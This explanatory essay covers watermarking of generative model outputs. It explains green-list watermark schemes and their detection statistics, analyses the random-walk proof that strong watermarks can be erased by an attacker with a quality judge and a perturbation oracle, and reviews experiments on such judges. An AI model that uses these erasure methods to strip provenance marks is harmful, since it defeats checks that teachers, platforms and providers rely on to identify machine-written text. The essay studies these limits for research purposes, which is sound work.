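# Random-walk impossibility results for strong watermarking of generative models

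## What is a strong watermark, and what would count as removing it?

A generative model is a program that takes a prompt, such as a question or a description of a picture, and produces an answer partly by chance, so the same prompt usually gives different answers each time. To watermark the answers, the company that runs the model biases its random choices to form a pattern too faint for a reader to notice. A second program, the detector, can later test a text or an image for the pattern.

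Companies have recently begun using text watermarks in their products. Google uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini models, and Anthropic has announced a version of it for future Claude models, as Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026) note in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content where technically feasible. Anthropic says in a help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, that it will watermark text from Claude models launched on or after August 2, 2026, wherever it offers them. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* that, according to the company, the mark survives copying and some editing but may fail on short or factual passages.

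Saying that a watermark survives "some editing" leaves open whether it survives a deliberate attempt to remove it. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that an attacker who can judge quality and make suitable small random edits can remove any watermark without making the output worse. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tried such attacks on real schemes and reported that they mostly fail. Part of the dispute is over what counts as removing a watermark.

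### The green-list scheme

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to them. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) adds a step just before the draw. A hash function turns the previous token into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token. That number seeds a random-number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half.

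In the "hard" version of the scheme, the model may pick only green tokens. This spoils the text wherever the next word is nearly forced. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but the split has an even chance of making "Obama" red. The "soft" version therefore adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones available. This multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ = 2. Where many tokens are about equally likely, the model then picks green roughly 88% of the time instead of 50%. Where one token is close to certain, δ is too small to change the outcome.

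The detector does not need the model. It works out the split again at each position from the token before, and counts how many tokens are green. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should land on green about half the time, so a text of T tokens should contain about T/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √T/2. If G is the number of green tokens in the text, the z-score gives the surplus in standard deviations:

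z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2)

Suppose a text of 200 words, treating each word as one token, has 144 green ones. Unmarked text would average 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.07, so z = 44/7.07, or about 6.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text as watermarked when z exceeds 4. For 200 words, that takes at least 129 green ones, which unmarked text would reach by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

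They tested this on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with prompts from news-like web text. With δ = 2, passages of about 200 tokens averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. With δ = 1, it missed 23%. Most of the misses at δ = 2 came from low-entropy text, in which each word largely determines the next. Typically the model was reproducing a memorized passage almost word for word, so the watermark had no real alternatives to favor. Any watermark of this kind has this limit, because a prompt with only one good answer leaves no choice of words that could carry a signal.

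### Secret keys and who can run the detector

As described so far, the scheme lets anyone who knows the hash function and the generator recompute the lists and deliberately swap green words for red ones. The provider can prevent this by mixing a secret key, a random string, into the hash, so that the lists look random to anyone without the key. An attacker could still collect a lot of marked text and tabulate which words follow which. Seeding each list with several preceding tokens instead of one makes this impractical, but it also makes the watermark more fragile, because changing a single word then changes the lists at several later positions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a window of two or three tokens as a compromise.

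With secret detection, only someone who holds the key can run the detector. A provider might keep the key on its own servers and answer queries about particular texts, but it must then watch for people who submit variants of a text until one goes undetected. With public detection, anyone can run the detector. For green lists, this means publishing the lists, which lets anyone who can detect the mark also forge it. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) defines a more demanding public scheme, in which a secret key embeds the mark and a separate public key detects it, so outsiders can check for a mark but can't forge one.

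Zhang and colleagues focus on secret detection because it is harder for the attacker, and an attack that works without the key also works when the detector is public. They define a watermarking scheme as a pair of efficient algorithms, Watermark and Detect. Watermark takes a model M and returns a secret key k and a modified model M_k. Detect takes the key, a prompt x and an output y, and returns 1 if it finds the mark and 0 otherwise. The definition favors the defender, since Watermark may use the model's internal parameters and Detect sees the prompt. The green-list detector doesn't need the prompt, and someone checking a document of unknown origin would rarely have it.

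### False alarms and misses

The false negative rate, ε_neg, bounds the chance that the detector misses an unedited output of the marked model. The false positive rate, ε_pos, is the largest chance that it flags an output chosen without regard to the key.

A watermark detector's false positive rate is a probability over the random choice of key. For any essay chosen before the key is drawn, the probability that the detector flags it is at most ε_pos. This bound requires no assumption about how people write. General-purpose "AI detectors" have no such guarantee. They look for habits typical of machine prose, with no key to average over, and may repeatedly misjudge the same kind of writer. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that several of these detectors are biased against non-native English speakers.

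Practical schemes only approximate this ideal. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", each repetition of the name in a human-written article adds a green token, and enough repetitions could trigger a false alarm. Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose counting each such pair only once.

How low the false positive rate has to be depends on the use. A professor who checks 1,000 honest essays at a rate of 5%, a common setting in research, should expect 50 false accusations. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, the expected number is 0.03. Raising the detection threshold lowers the false positive rate but makes the detector miss more watermarked text, so a provider has to balance the two kinds of error.

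### Strong and weak watermarks

Low error rates on unaltered text don't show that a watermark can survive tampering. For example, a provider could end every answer with the sentence "This text was generated by an AI model." A detector looking for that sentence would almost never miss an unaltered answer and would seldom flag a human one, but anybody could delete the sentence. A watermark also needs to be hard to remove, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish two standards for this.

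A weak watermark need only survive a stated set of changes. At the least, it should survive copying and pasting. More ambitious versions allow the attacker to alter a certain share of the words, or to shift each pixel of an image by a small amount. For example, suppose a text marked with the hard green list has 1,000 tokens, all green, and an attacker who knows the full lists changes 200 of them in the most damaging way. Each change can turn both its own position and the next one red, so 600 green tokens remain, and z is still about 6.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that removing the mark from a long text means changing about a quarter of the tokens or more.

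That calculation does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who rewrites the whole text, and recent papers acknowledge this fairly openly. The robustness tests in *Look It Up* (2026) limit the attacker to 10% of the tokens. *CORE-BREW* (2026) aims to withstand "moderate" edits and makes no claim about arbitrary rewording that keeps the meaning. Weak watermarks are still useful. They can help developers keep machine-written text out of training data, and they make casual cheating less convenient. Some also have mathematical guarantees.

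A strong watermark is one that no efficient attacker can remove without damaging the output. *Watermarking in the Sand*, an account for general readers by Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), assumes that the attacker can prompt the marked model, read its replies and run weaker models freely, but has no open access to another model of comparable ability. An attacker with an equally good unmarked model would simply use that model, which would tell us nothing about watermarks. Harel-Canada and colleagues impose the same restriction.

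### A successful erasure attack

Zhang and colleagues make "unless the changes damage the output" precise with a quality function Q, which takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well y answers x. Q must be able to score any output, including one a person wrote, and it cannot depend on the model under study.

Now suppose the marked model answers prompt x with y, and the attacker, who sees x and y but not the key, turns y into y′. The attack breaks the scheme with probability ε if, for every model the scheme covers and every prompt,

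Pr[ Detect_k(x, y′) = 0 and Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y) ] ≥ ε

The probability is over the key and the random choices of the model and the attacker. Both conditions must hold for the same output. A blank page satisfies only the first, and returning y unchanged satisfies only the second. A scheme is strong if no efficient attacker can reach a meaningful ε. An attacker without the key generally cannot do better than 1 − ε_pos, because even a text unrelated to the key can trigger the detector with probability ε_pos. The definition can be loosened to allow a small drop in quality, which is closer to practice, where nobody has a perfect measure of Q.

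### Fitness to the prompt or sameness of meaning?

Earlier work mostly assumed an attacker who rewords a text but keeps its meaning. This definition requires only that y′ answer the prompt as well as y did, so y′ need not resemble y. The standard example from Zhang and colleagues is a student who has a model write an essay. In a talk, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, co-author Boaz Barak said that the student just wants an A, so any other essay that would earn the same grade will do. Similarly, a propagandist who asks for a fake news story about some event doesn't care which details the model invents.

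The choice also has a technical reason. If the prompt asks for a story, the model is free to pick the characters' names and looks, and a watermarking scheme could hide its signal in those details. An attacker who had to preserve every detail might then be unable to remove the mark. A general impossibility result therefore needs a definition that lets the attacker change the details too.

The obvious objection is that many people do care about the details, because they put generated text into articles, emails and reports and want to keep the facts and arguments they have already read and approved. Diaa and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it evades the detector and preserves a set percentage of the original's content, because an attacker who throws the content away "gains nothing from the provider." *PASA* (2026) likewise considers attackers who may change a text in any way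 that preserves its meaning. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) overstates the impossibility result by describing it as one about attackers who can alter content without restriction, since the attacker's text must still answer the prompt as well as the original did.

Zhang and colleagues reply that details fixed by the prompt cannot carry the watermark signal. If the user specified the characters' names, the model could not encode anything in them, so the attacker can leave them unchanged without preserving any of the watermark. Users can put whatever they need into the prompt, and a faithful quality function will then give a lower score to any output that changes it.

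This answers the objection for anything the user knew to ask for, but it works less well for content the user finds in the output and decides to keep. A manager might request a market report and like an argument in it that wasn't in the prompt. The model chose that argument freely, so part of the signal may lie in the choice, and adding the argument to a new prompt afterwards does not remove any such signal. By the definition above, a report with a different but equally good argument would count as a successful erasure, even though the manager would have no use for it.

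How much this distinction matters depends on where a scheme puts its signal. Green lists act on the choice of words, so an attacker can often reword a passage without changing what it says. Other schemes mark sentences, or parts of sentences, according to their meaning, and for these the two standards can give very different results. Diaa and colleagues tested their own k-SwordStamp, which marks units smaller than a sentence, against an attacker with access to the detector and its secret key. At the largest search budget, 85.4% of the rewrites evaded detection, but only 39.7% both evaded detection and kept at least 90% of the original content. Some of the rewrites that failed on content may still have been good answers to the prompt.

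## How does the random-walk argument work, and what does it prove?

The proof by Zhang and colleagues depends on judging the attacker's text only by how well it answers the prompt, which leaves the attacker free to change anything else. The attacker starts from the marked answer and makes small random changes one at a time, rejecting any that lower the quality below its starting level. After enough changes, the text holds almost no information about the secret key, so a detector with a low false positive rate is unlikely to flag it.

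### Two oracles and a graph

This attack uses two oracles. In theoretical computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers one kind of question, and a proof can use one without specifying how it works.

The quality oracle gives the attacker the exact value of the quality function Q for any output.

The perturbation oracle, P, takes a prompt and an output and returns a randomly altered output. For text, P might blank out a few consecutive words and let a small language model fill the gap. For an image, it might repaint one small square. Zhang and colleagues call P "ε_pert-preserving" if, for every prompt x and every output y,

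Pr[ Q(x, P(x, y)) ≥ Q(x, y) ] ≥ ε_pert

The argument works for any fixed ε_pert above zero. With ε_pert = 0.1, nine changes in ten may damage the text, but the attacker can make more tries. Zhang and colleagues point out that a watermarking scheme needs more than this because it has to find good alternatives reliably.

The condition is almost trivial by itself, because a program that returned every text unchanged would satisfy it with ε_pert = 1. The argument depends on how far repeated changes can move a text, which the high-quality graph describes.

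For a prompt x and a quality bar q, the graph G(x, q) has one point for every output that scores at least q. An arrow runs from y to y′ if P can turn y into y′ in a single call, and its weight is the probability of that happening. The weights can differ in the two directions, and an arrow may run only one way. The graph does not depend on the secret key, because P and Q are fixed before the provider draws one.

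### The attack, step by step

The attacker receives the prompt x and the marked output y, and does the following:

1. Score y with the quality oracle, and call the result q₀.
2. Ask the perturbation oracle for an altered version of the current text, which at the start is y.
3. Score the altered version. If it scores at least q₀, it becomes the current text. Otherwise, discard it and keep the current text.
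4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a preset number of times, t, and output the current text.

Zhang and colleagues present this loop as Algorithm 1. The version in their proof also counts the accepted changes and stops with an error message if there are too few.

The quality threshold stays at q₀ throughout the walk, so a text can improve to well above q₀ and later fall back to it. The argument needs this because the walk must be able to move freely among all outputs that meet the threshold. If the attacker instead compared each new version with the previous one, quality could never fall, and the walk could not return to a slightly worse text it had left.

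The steps in the loop don't depend on the watermark, so the same attacker works against green-list schemes, schemes that watermark meaning, and schemes not yet invented. The attacker only needs to know roughly how large t should be.

### Where a long random walk ends up

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it. The attacker's successive texts form a Markov chain because P takes only the prompt and the current text as input.

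As a toy example of what a long chain does, suppose a good answer to some prompt has 100 slots, each of which can hold either of two equally good synonyms. This gives 2^100 good answers, or about 10^30. The key randomly assigns green to one synonym in each slot, and the marked model always picks the green one. P chooses a slot at random and flips a coin to decide which of the two words goes there. Since all versions are equally good, the attacker keeps every change.

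Once P has redrawn a slot, its word is green with probability one half, whatever was there before. After 1,000 steps, the chance that any slot has not been redrawn is at most 100 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.4%. The walk is then almost equally likely to be at any of the 10^30 versions, even though it has visited at most about 1,000 of them. A detector that flags z-scores above 4 flags only versions with at least 71 green words, and the chance that a random version has that many is about 2 in 100,000.

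A long walk settles into its stationary distribution, written π, which is a distribution that one more step of the walk leaves unchanged. In the toy example, π gives every version the same probability. Two properties of a finite graph guarantee that there is exactly one such distribution and that the walk approaches it from any starting point.

The graph must be irreducible, meaning that a walker can get from any output to any other. This can fail even when every good answer looks close to many others. Suppose an answer contains the words "colour" and "favour", and the judge marks down any text that mixes British and American spelling. An oracle that edits one word at a time can't get from the British version to the American one without passing through a mixed version that falls below the bar. The two versions then lie in separate parts of the graph. An oracle that can edit both words at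 once connects them. (Zhang and colleagues gloss "irreducible" in their appendix as having no leaf nodes, which is too weak, because a graph in two separate pieces may have no leaf nodes either.)

The graph must also be aperiodic, meaning that the numbers of steps in which the walk can return to its starting point aren't all multiples of some number greater than one. If P in the toy example always swapped the chosen word for its synonym instead of flipping a coin, the number of slots that differ from the original would be even after an even number of steps and odd after an odd number. The distribution would alternate forever instead of settling. An attacker can prevent this by skipping each step with probability one half, which roughly doubles the length of the walk. Harel-Canada and colleagues expect graphs of this size to be aperiodic anyway.

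The mixing time is the number of steps the walk needs to come within a chosen distance, ε_dist, of its stationary distribution from any starting state. *Spectral gap of nonreversible Markov chains* (Chatterjee, 2023) describes it as roughly the time after which no test can reliably tell one starting state from another. The usual measure of distance is total variation, which *General mixing time bounds for finite Markov chains* (Jerison, 2013) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.

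Total variation suits watermarks because it bounds the difference in probability for every set of outputs, including the set that a detector flags under a given key. If the walk's distribution is within 0.01 of π, the detector flags the walk's final text at most one percentage point more often than a random draw from π.

### Why a low false positive rate defeats the detector

Everything now depends on how often the detector flags a draw from π. Suppose for the moment that the bar q is a fixed number. Then π depends on the prompt, the two oracles and q, and the key has no influence on it. Let Z be an output drawn from π. Averaging over both Z and the key gives

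Pr[ Detect_k(x, Z) = 1 ] = Σ_y π(y) · Pr_k[ Detect_k(x, y) = 1 ] ≤ ε_pos

The inequality holds because the false positive rate covers every output y, so at most a share ε_pos of the keys would lead the detector to flag any given y. The average of these shares is therefore also at most ε_pos. The detector treats the attacker's final text much as it treats an essay by somebody who has never used the model, and the provider has promised not to flag such essays.

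The same line shows that a provider can catch texts from a fully mixed walk only by accepting false alarms at the same rate. If a detector caught half of all draws from π, the average in the middle would be at least one half. Some output y would then trigger the detector under at least half of all keys, and a human could have written y.

The random-walk argument does not depend on where the scheme puts its signal. If the watermark is in an essay's choice of arguments, the walk has to reach essays with other arguments. The quality standard allows such essays, but the perturbation oracle must be able to reach them.

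### The theorem and its three lemmas

Zhang and colleagues state the result in a short form (Theorem 2) and a detailed form (Theorem 6). The detailed form is easier to follow because it has a separate factor for each way the attack can fail.

It starts by choosing a percentile, v. For each model and prompt that the scheme covers, consider the quality of the marked outputs over all possible keys, and take the v-th percentile. The lowest of these values over all models and prompts is q_min. Theorem 6 then has three conditions:

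1. The watermarking scheme has a false positive rate of at most ε_pos.
2. The perturbation oracle is ε_pert-preserving.
3. For every model, every prompt and every bar q between q_min and 1, the graph G(x, q) is irreducible and aperiodic.

Let t_max be the largest mixing time among these graphs, for a chosen distance ε_dist. Under the three conditions, an attacker who calls P at most t times breaks the scheme with probability

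ε = (1 − v/100) · (1 − ε_pos) · (1 − ε_dist) · (1 − ε_short)

Here ε_short is the chance that the attacker runs short of accepted changes. It is the probability that t independent tries, each of which succeeds with probability ε_pert, produce fewer than t_max successes:

ε_short = Σ C(t, k) · ε_pert^k · (1 − ε_pert)^(t−k), summed over k from 0 to t_max − 1

C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the t tries succeed. The proof uses three lemmas, which together give three of the four factors.

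Lemma 1 shows that the marked output, where the walk starts, scores at least q_min with probability at least 1 − v/100. The attack's guarantee depends on this because the third condition covers only thresholds at or above q_min. The bound follows from the definition of a percentile, provided that the percentile weights each output by how often the model produces it. Read literally, the paper's notation takes the percentile over the list of distinct scores instead, which could put q_min above the scores of almost all the outputs the model actually produces.

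Lemma 2 deals with rejected changes. The current text always scores at least q₀, and P returns something at least as good with probability at least ε_pert, so each try is accepted with at least that probability. For any k, the attacker is therefore at least as likely to get k or more accepted changes in t tries as to get k or more heads in t tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε_pert. This gives the factor 1 − ε_short.

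The attacker keeps a change only if it scores at least q₀, so the accepted texts form a random walk on the graph G(x, q₀). This graph is irreducible and aperiodic if the model's original output scored at least q_min. If the walk also makes at least t_max moves, Lemma 3 shows that it mixes, meaning that the final text's distribution lies within ε_dist of the stationary distribution.

The remaining factor, 1 − ε_pos, comes from the false positive argument. The final text meets the quality requirement because every text on the walk scores at least q₀.

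Suppose the third condition holds down to the 10th percentile of quality, the false positive rate is 0.01, the walk comes within 0.01 of its stationary distribution, and the attacker has more than enough queries. The success probability is then 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1, or about 0.88. Most of the 12% shortfall comes from the percentile. The theorem counts every marked output below the 10th percentile as a failure because it assumes nothing about the graphs at lower quality bars, though the attack might well work there too. If the condition held down to a quality of zero, v would be 0 and the success probability would be about 0.98, just under the ceiling of 1 − ε_pos = 0.99.

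Theorem 2 sets v at 50, so that q_min comes from median quality. If ε_dist and ε_short are close to zero, the formula becomes

ε ≈ (1 − ε_pos) / 2

With a false positive rate of 1/10, Corollary 1 gives (9/10)/2 = 9/20, or 45%. The factor of one half comes from choosing the median and does not measure how hard the watermark is to remove.

Theorem 2 also puts the number of calls to P on the order of t_max/ε_pert, because the attacker needs t_max accepted changes and each takes at most 1/ε_pert tries on average. Suppose t_max is 1,000 and half of all changes preserve quality. With exactly 2,000 calls, the attacker would run short almost half the time. With 2,200 calls, the expected number of accepted changes is 1,100 with a standard deviation of about 23, so the chance of getting fewer than 1,000 is about 1 in 100,000. A modest number of extra calls therefore makes ε_short negligible. Corollary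 1 sets ε_pert to 1/2, so the number of calls is on the order of t_max.

### Does the quality bar leak the key?

The false positive argument above treated the bar as a fixed number. In the attack, the bar is q₀, the score of the marked output, which the marked model produced using the key. Zhang and colleagues say that the stationary distribution is independent of the key because P is, but the distribution also depends on q₀, which can carry information about the key. They define q_min over all possible keys to make the independence explicit. This makes the theorem's assumption independent of the key, but the attack still uses q₀ as the bar.

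A contrived scheme shows that the gap is real. Suppose outputs have 100 quality levels, and each key specifies one level, chosen at random. The marked model always answers with an output at that level, and the detector flags exactly the outputs at that level. Any given output has only one level, so the detector flags it with probability 0.01 over the choice of key, which is the false positive rate.

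Now suppose each level holds 100 times as many outputs as the next one up. Half the time, P proposes an output one level down. The other half, it proposes one at random from the current level and all the levels above it. All three conditions of the theorem hold. But a walk that rejects every output below its starting level will spend about 99% of its time on that level, because the levels above hold so few outputs. The attack therefore usually ends on the starting level, the only one the detector flags, even though by the theorem's formula it should nearly always succeed.

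An attacker could beat this scheme by stopping at the first text that scored higher than the original, unless the original was already at the top level. So the example shows that the printed attack can fail and its proof is wrong, but it leaves open whether some other attacker always succeeds. Two small changes to the attack repair the argument.

One option is for the attacker to pick a quality threshold b before seeing the watermarked output, go ahead only if the output scores at least b, and walk among outputs that score at least b. The stationary distribution then doesn't depend on the key. The final text is guaranteed to score at least b but may score less than q₀, so this attack meets the looser definition of success, which tolerates a small drop in quality.

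It is also safer to add the chances of failure than to multiply the chances of success, because the keys that lead to good outputs might also be the keys that flag more. Adding them gives

ε ≥ 1 − v/100 − ε_pos − ε_dist − ε_short

With the earlier numbers and b set at the 10th percentile, this is 1 − 0.10 − 0.01 − 0.01, which is still 0.88.

The other repair keeps q₀ as the quality threshold but assumes that quality takes only a few values, such as whole-number grades from 1 to 10. Each grade has its own stationary distribution, fixed before the provider draws the key, and the detector flags a draw from any one of them with probability at most ε_pos. By a union bound, if we take one draw for each of the ten grades, the detector flags at least one of them with probability at most 10 · ε_pos. This bound holds whichever grade the marked output gets. With a false positive rate of 0.01, the detector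 could flag the final text up to 10% of the time, and the success probability in the example falls to 0.79. With a rate of 3 in 100,000, the loss is only 0.03%. The contrived scheme has 100 levels and a rate of 0.01, so the bound is 100% and correctly gives no guarantee.

Attackers whose judge gives finely graded scores can combine the two repairs by rounding q₀ down to the nearest tenth and using the result as the threshold. There are then only about ten possible thresholds, and the attackers lose at most 0.1 in quality.

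### Two ways of counting steps

Lemma 3 has a smaller flaw. The random walk in the theorem takes a step only when the attacker accepts a change, but the attacker stops after a fixed number of calls to P, whether or not it accepts the resulting changes. Counting calls gives a different distribution over texts than counting accepted changes, because the attacker stays longer on texts for which most changes fail.

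Suppose there are only two good outputs, A and B, and every accepted change is equally likely to lead to either. An attacker who stops after a fixed number of accepted changes will end at each output half the time. But suppose attempts to change A always succeed, while attempts to change B succeed one time in ten. An attacker who stops after a fixed number of attempts, including failed ones, will end at B about 91% of the time.

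This does not affect the conclusion. The attacker can stop after a fixed number of accepted changes, which produces exactly the walk that the theorem describes. Alternatively, one can count each rejection as a step on which the walk stays put, and use the mixing time of that slower walk. If the bar is fixed in advance, neither walk's distribution depends on the key.

### Formulas that hold only for some graphs

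Zhang and colleagues also quote two general facts about random walks on directed graphs. Neither holds for directed graphs in general.

Their Theorem 3 gives a formula for the stationary distribution in which each output's probability is proportional to the total weight of the arrows leaving it. The formula is right if the arrows between any two outputs have the same weight in both directions, as in an undirected graph. Otherwise it can fail, even with only two outputs. Suppose P turns A into B one time in ten, turns B into A nine times in ten, and otherwise leaves the text alone. The arrows leaving each output, including the ones that lead back to it, have a total weight of 1, so the formula gives each output probability one half. The walk actually spends 90% of its time at A. This error doesn't affect the proof, which never uses the formula and requires only that a single stationary distribution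 exists.

Their Theorem 5 bounds the mixing time. Write the probabilities of all possible moves in a large table, called the transition matrix, and let g be the second-largest of its eigenvalues in absolute value. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how repeated application of a matrix stretches or shrinks different patterns. Roughly speaking, g says how much of the most stubborn trace of the starting point is left after each step. With π_min for the smallest probability in the stationary distribution, Theorem 5 says that the mixing time is at most a constant times

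1/(1 − g) · log( 1 / (π_min · ε_dist) )

This is a standard bound for reversible chains. A chain is reversible if, in the long run, the walk goes from y to y′ as often as it goes from y′ to y. The definition of a perturbation oracle doesn't require reversibility. A model that replaces words might go from "big" to "large" to "sizable" and back to "big" more often than it goes the other way. Chatterjee gives an extreme case, a walk that always moves one step in the same direction around a circle. This walk is periodic as well as nonreversible, and it never mixes.

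Jerison shows that the upper bound doesn't extend to nonreversible chains. For a chain whose stationary distribution gives N states equal probability, the bound would grow like log N times 1/(1 − g), but Jerison describes a nonreversible chain of this kind whose mixing time grows like N times 1/(1 − g). In the toy example, N is 10^30 and log N is about 69. Jerison also proves a bound that covers every chain that converges, but it contains the factor N, so it is too large to be useful for a graph of essays.

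Other bounds do without reversibility and keep the logarithm. Jerison and Chatterjee both describe one due to the mathematician James Fill, which replaces g with a number α computed from the chain together with a copy of it run backward in time:

mixing time ≤ 1/(1 − α) · log( 1 / (2 · ε_dist · √π_min) ), rounded up

The drawback is that α can equal 1 even for a chain that converges, and then the bound is infinite.

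A further bound uses the bottleneck ratio, Φ. Take any set of outputs that holds at most half of the stationary probability, and ask how likely a walker inside it is to leave on the next step. Φ is the smallest such chance over all these sets. For a "lazy" walk, which stays put at least half the time at every output, the mixing time is at most

2/Φ² · log( 1 / (ε_dist · π_min) ), rounded up

An attacker can make any walk lazy by flipping a coin before each step and moving only on heads, so this bound is always available in principle.

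Most of the impossibility argument holds without Theorem 5. An irreducible and aperiodic walk on a finite graph converges to a single stationary distribution. If the walk comes within 1/4 of that distribution in t steps, every further t steps at least halve the remaining distance. Neither fact requires the walk to be reversible. The success probability and the count of t_max/ε_pert calls also hold if t_max means the true mixing time. Theorem 6 as printed uses the eigenvalue formula to set the walk's length, which could be too short for a nonreversible walk.

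The attack's running time is proportional to 1/(1 − g) only if the walk is reversible, but Harel-Canada and colleagues summarize the theorem without this condition. Even for a reversible walk, the formula would be hard to use because, as they note, the transition matrix is far too large for anyone to compute g.

### A conditional theorem

The proof shows only that the attack works if these oracles exist. A provider could still have a strong watermark if attackers can't judge quality well, or if every perturbation oracle available to them mixes too slowly. The proof doesn't rule out either possibility for any real model, and it doesn't give a value for t_max.

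That number could be enormous without violating any of the three conditions. Chatterjee cites a result that every Markov chain needs at least 1/(4Φ) steps to come within 1/4 of its stationary distribution. Suppose the good essays on some topic fall into two equally large families, and a typical edit has a one-in-a-trillion chance of crossing from one to the other. The graph is still irreducible, so the theorem still applies. But the walk needs at least 250 billion steps, which would take about 8,000 years at one step per second. Zhang and colleagues assume that nothing like this happens when they call their attacker efficient. Experiments are needed to determine whether real text behaves this way.

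At the other extreme, a strong enough perturbation oracle makes the theorem trivial. If the oracle ignored the current text and used an equally good unmarked model to write a fresh answer, the walk would mix in one step, but the attacker would not have needed the marked text. The theorem therefore matters only for perturbation oracles that a weaker attacker can build.

Such an attacker faces a trade-off in how much to change at each step. With larger changes, the walk mixes in fewer steps, but a weak model is less likely to preserve quality, so ε_pert falls. If small edits mixed in 10,000 steps and preserved quality half the time, the attack would need about 20,000 calls. If rewriting the whole answer mixed in one step but matched the original's quality one time in a million, the attack would need about a million calls.

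The third condition requires the graph to be connected at every quality threshold from q_min to 1, because the walk may never fall below its starting score. Two excellent essays might be easy to connect through a mediocre draft, but a walk that starts from an excellent essay can't use that route.

Zhang and colleagues discuss two ways the condition could fail. If a prompt has a single correct answer, P has no other good output to move to, but the response to such a prompt can't carry a watermark anyway. Good outputs that the model would almost never write may also be disconnected from the rest of the graph. Zhang and colleagues suggest weighting each output by its probability under the model, so that such outputs hardly count. They say the argument still works with this change, but they don't write out that version of the proof.

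The theorem requires its conditions to hold for every prompt because it defines a successful attack as one that works on every prompt. But the proof handles each prompt separately, so if the conditions hold for essay questions and fail for legal contracts, the attack still removes watermarks from the essays.

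## Can an attacker judge quality well enough to guide the walk?

The attack in the proof discards any edit that lowers the true quality Q below its starting value. Nobody can compute Q for an essay, so a real attacker has to use a substitute judge, usually another language model.

### Checking and producing

Zhang and colleagues expect attackers to find good judges because checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. They extend this idea to text, images and sound, but acknowledge that they have no formal proof of it. They add that the judge only has to tell better from worse up to the quality of the watermarked model's own output.

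The first candidate for a judge is the watermarked model itself. The attacker can give it the prompt and the edited answer and ask for a grade. A model that writes good essays should be able to recognize them, and the grading adds no new watermark because the attacker copies none of the model's reply into the essay.

Another candidate is a reward model, a program that developers train to score answers, using people's choices between pairs of answers. Many are free to download. Zhang and colleagues used a small one in their attack on text. It missed repetition, wrong capitals and incoherent phrases, so they added a grammar corrector or a final check by GPT-3.5.

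To test whether the judge mattered, Zhang and colleagues had T5, the small model that supplied their edits, write 40 complete answers on its own. GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked model's answer every time. They concluded that the judge was crucial to the attack. However, the attack also started from a good text, and this comparison can't separate the two effects. A walk from the same text with no judge would have been a better test.

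### The Sandcastles benchmark

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested judges directly. They took 100 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, generated watermarked answers, and applied up to 20 successive random edits to each answer. After the 1st, 10th and 20th edits, several of the co-authors compared the edited text with the original. Without knowing which was which, they chose one of the two or called a tie.

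They made 795 such judgements. They preferred the original in 441 cases and the edited text in 13, and called the other 341 ties. A tie is good enough for an attacker, so Harel-Canada and colleagues labeled the ties and the 13 wins "preserved" and the rest "degraded". They kept 239 comparisons for testing (104 preserved and 135 degraded) and used the other 556 to fine-tune some of the judges on this task.

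They followed the suggestion to let the watermarked model grade its own text, and prompted Llama-3.1-70B in eight ways. Some prompts asked for a grade, and others asked which text was better or whether the second was at least as good. One told the model that the second text was an edited version of the first, and another also listed the changes. They also tested six reward models, each with a limit on how far the score could fall, as well as Prometheus 2 (an open model built for grading), GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o.

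The table gives some of their results, in percent. Precision is the share of approved texts that people had labeled preserved. RewardBench is a public test of how often a model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

| Judge | RewardBench | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told of the edit, fine-tuned | – | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, shown the changes, fine-tuned | – | 69.1 | 76.9 |
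| Llama-3.1-70B, shown the changes | – | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| InternLM2-20B (reward model) | 90.6 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, told of the edit | – | 84.6 | 66.9 |
| OffsetBias-8B (reward model) | 89.6 | 62.2 | 65.3 |
| ArmoRM-8B (reward model) | 90.4 | 65.7 | 64.3 |
| QRM-27B (reward model) | 94.4 | 50.7 | 57.0 |
| INF-ORM-70B (reward model) | 95.1 | 65.6 | 54.4 |
| Skywork-27B (reward model) | 94.3 | 43.5 | 26.4 |

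Without fine-tuning, the same Llama model's F1 ranged from 37.1 to 70.9 depending on how the question was worded. The lowest score came from a prompt where an edit passed only if the model ranked it above the original. People ranked the edit higher for 13 of 795 texts, so this standard was much stricter than the attack requires.

### What the 77% measures

The abstract of the published paper says that the best judges reach "77% accuracy", but 77.4 is an F1 score. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. F1 combines precision, P, with recall, R, which here is the share of preserved texts that the judge approves:

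F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Accuracy and F1 can differ a good deal. A judge that blocked every edit would be right about 135 of the 239 test texts, an accuracy of 56%, but its F1 for finding preserved texts would be zero.

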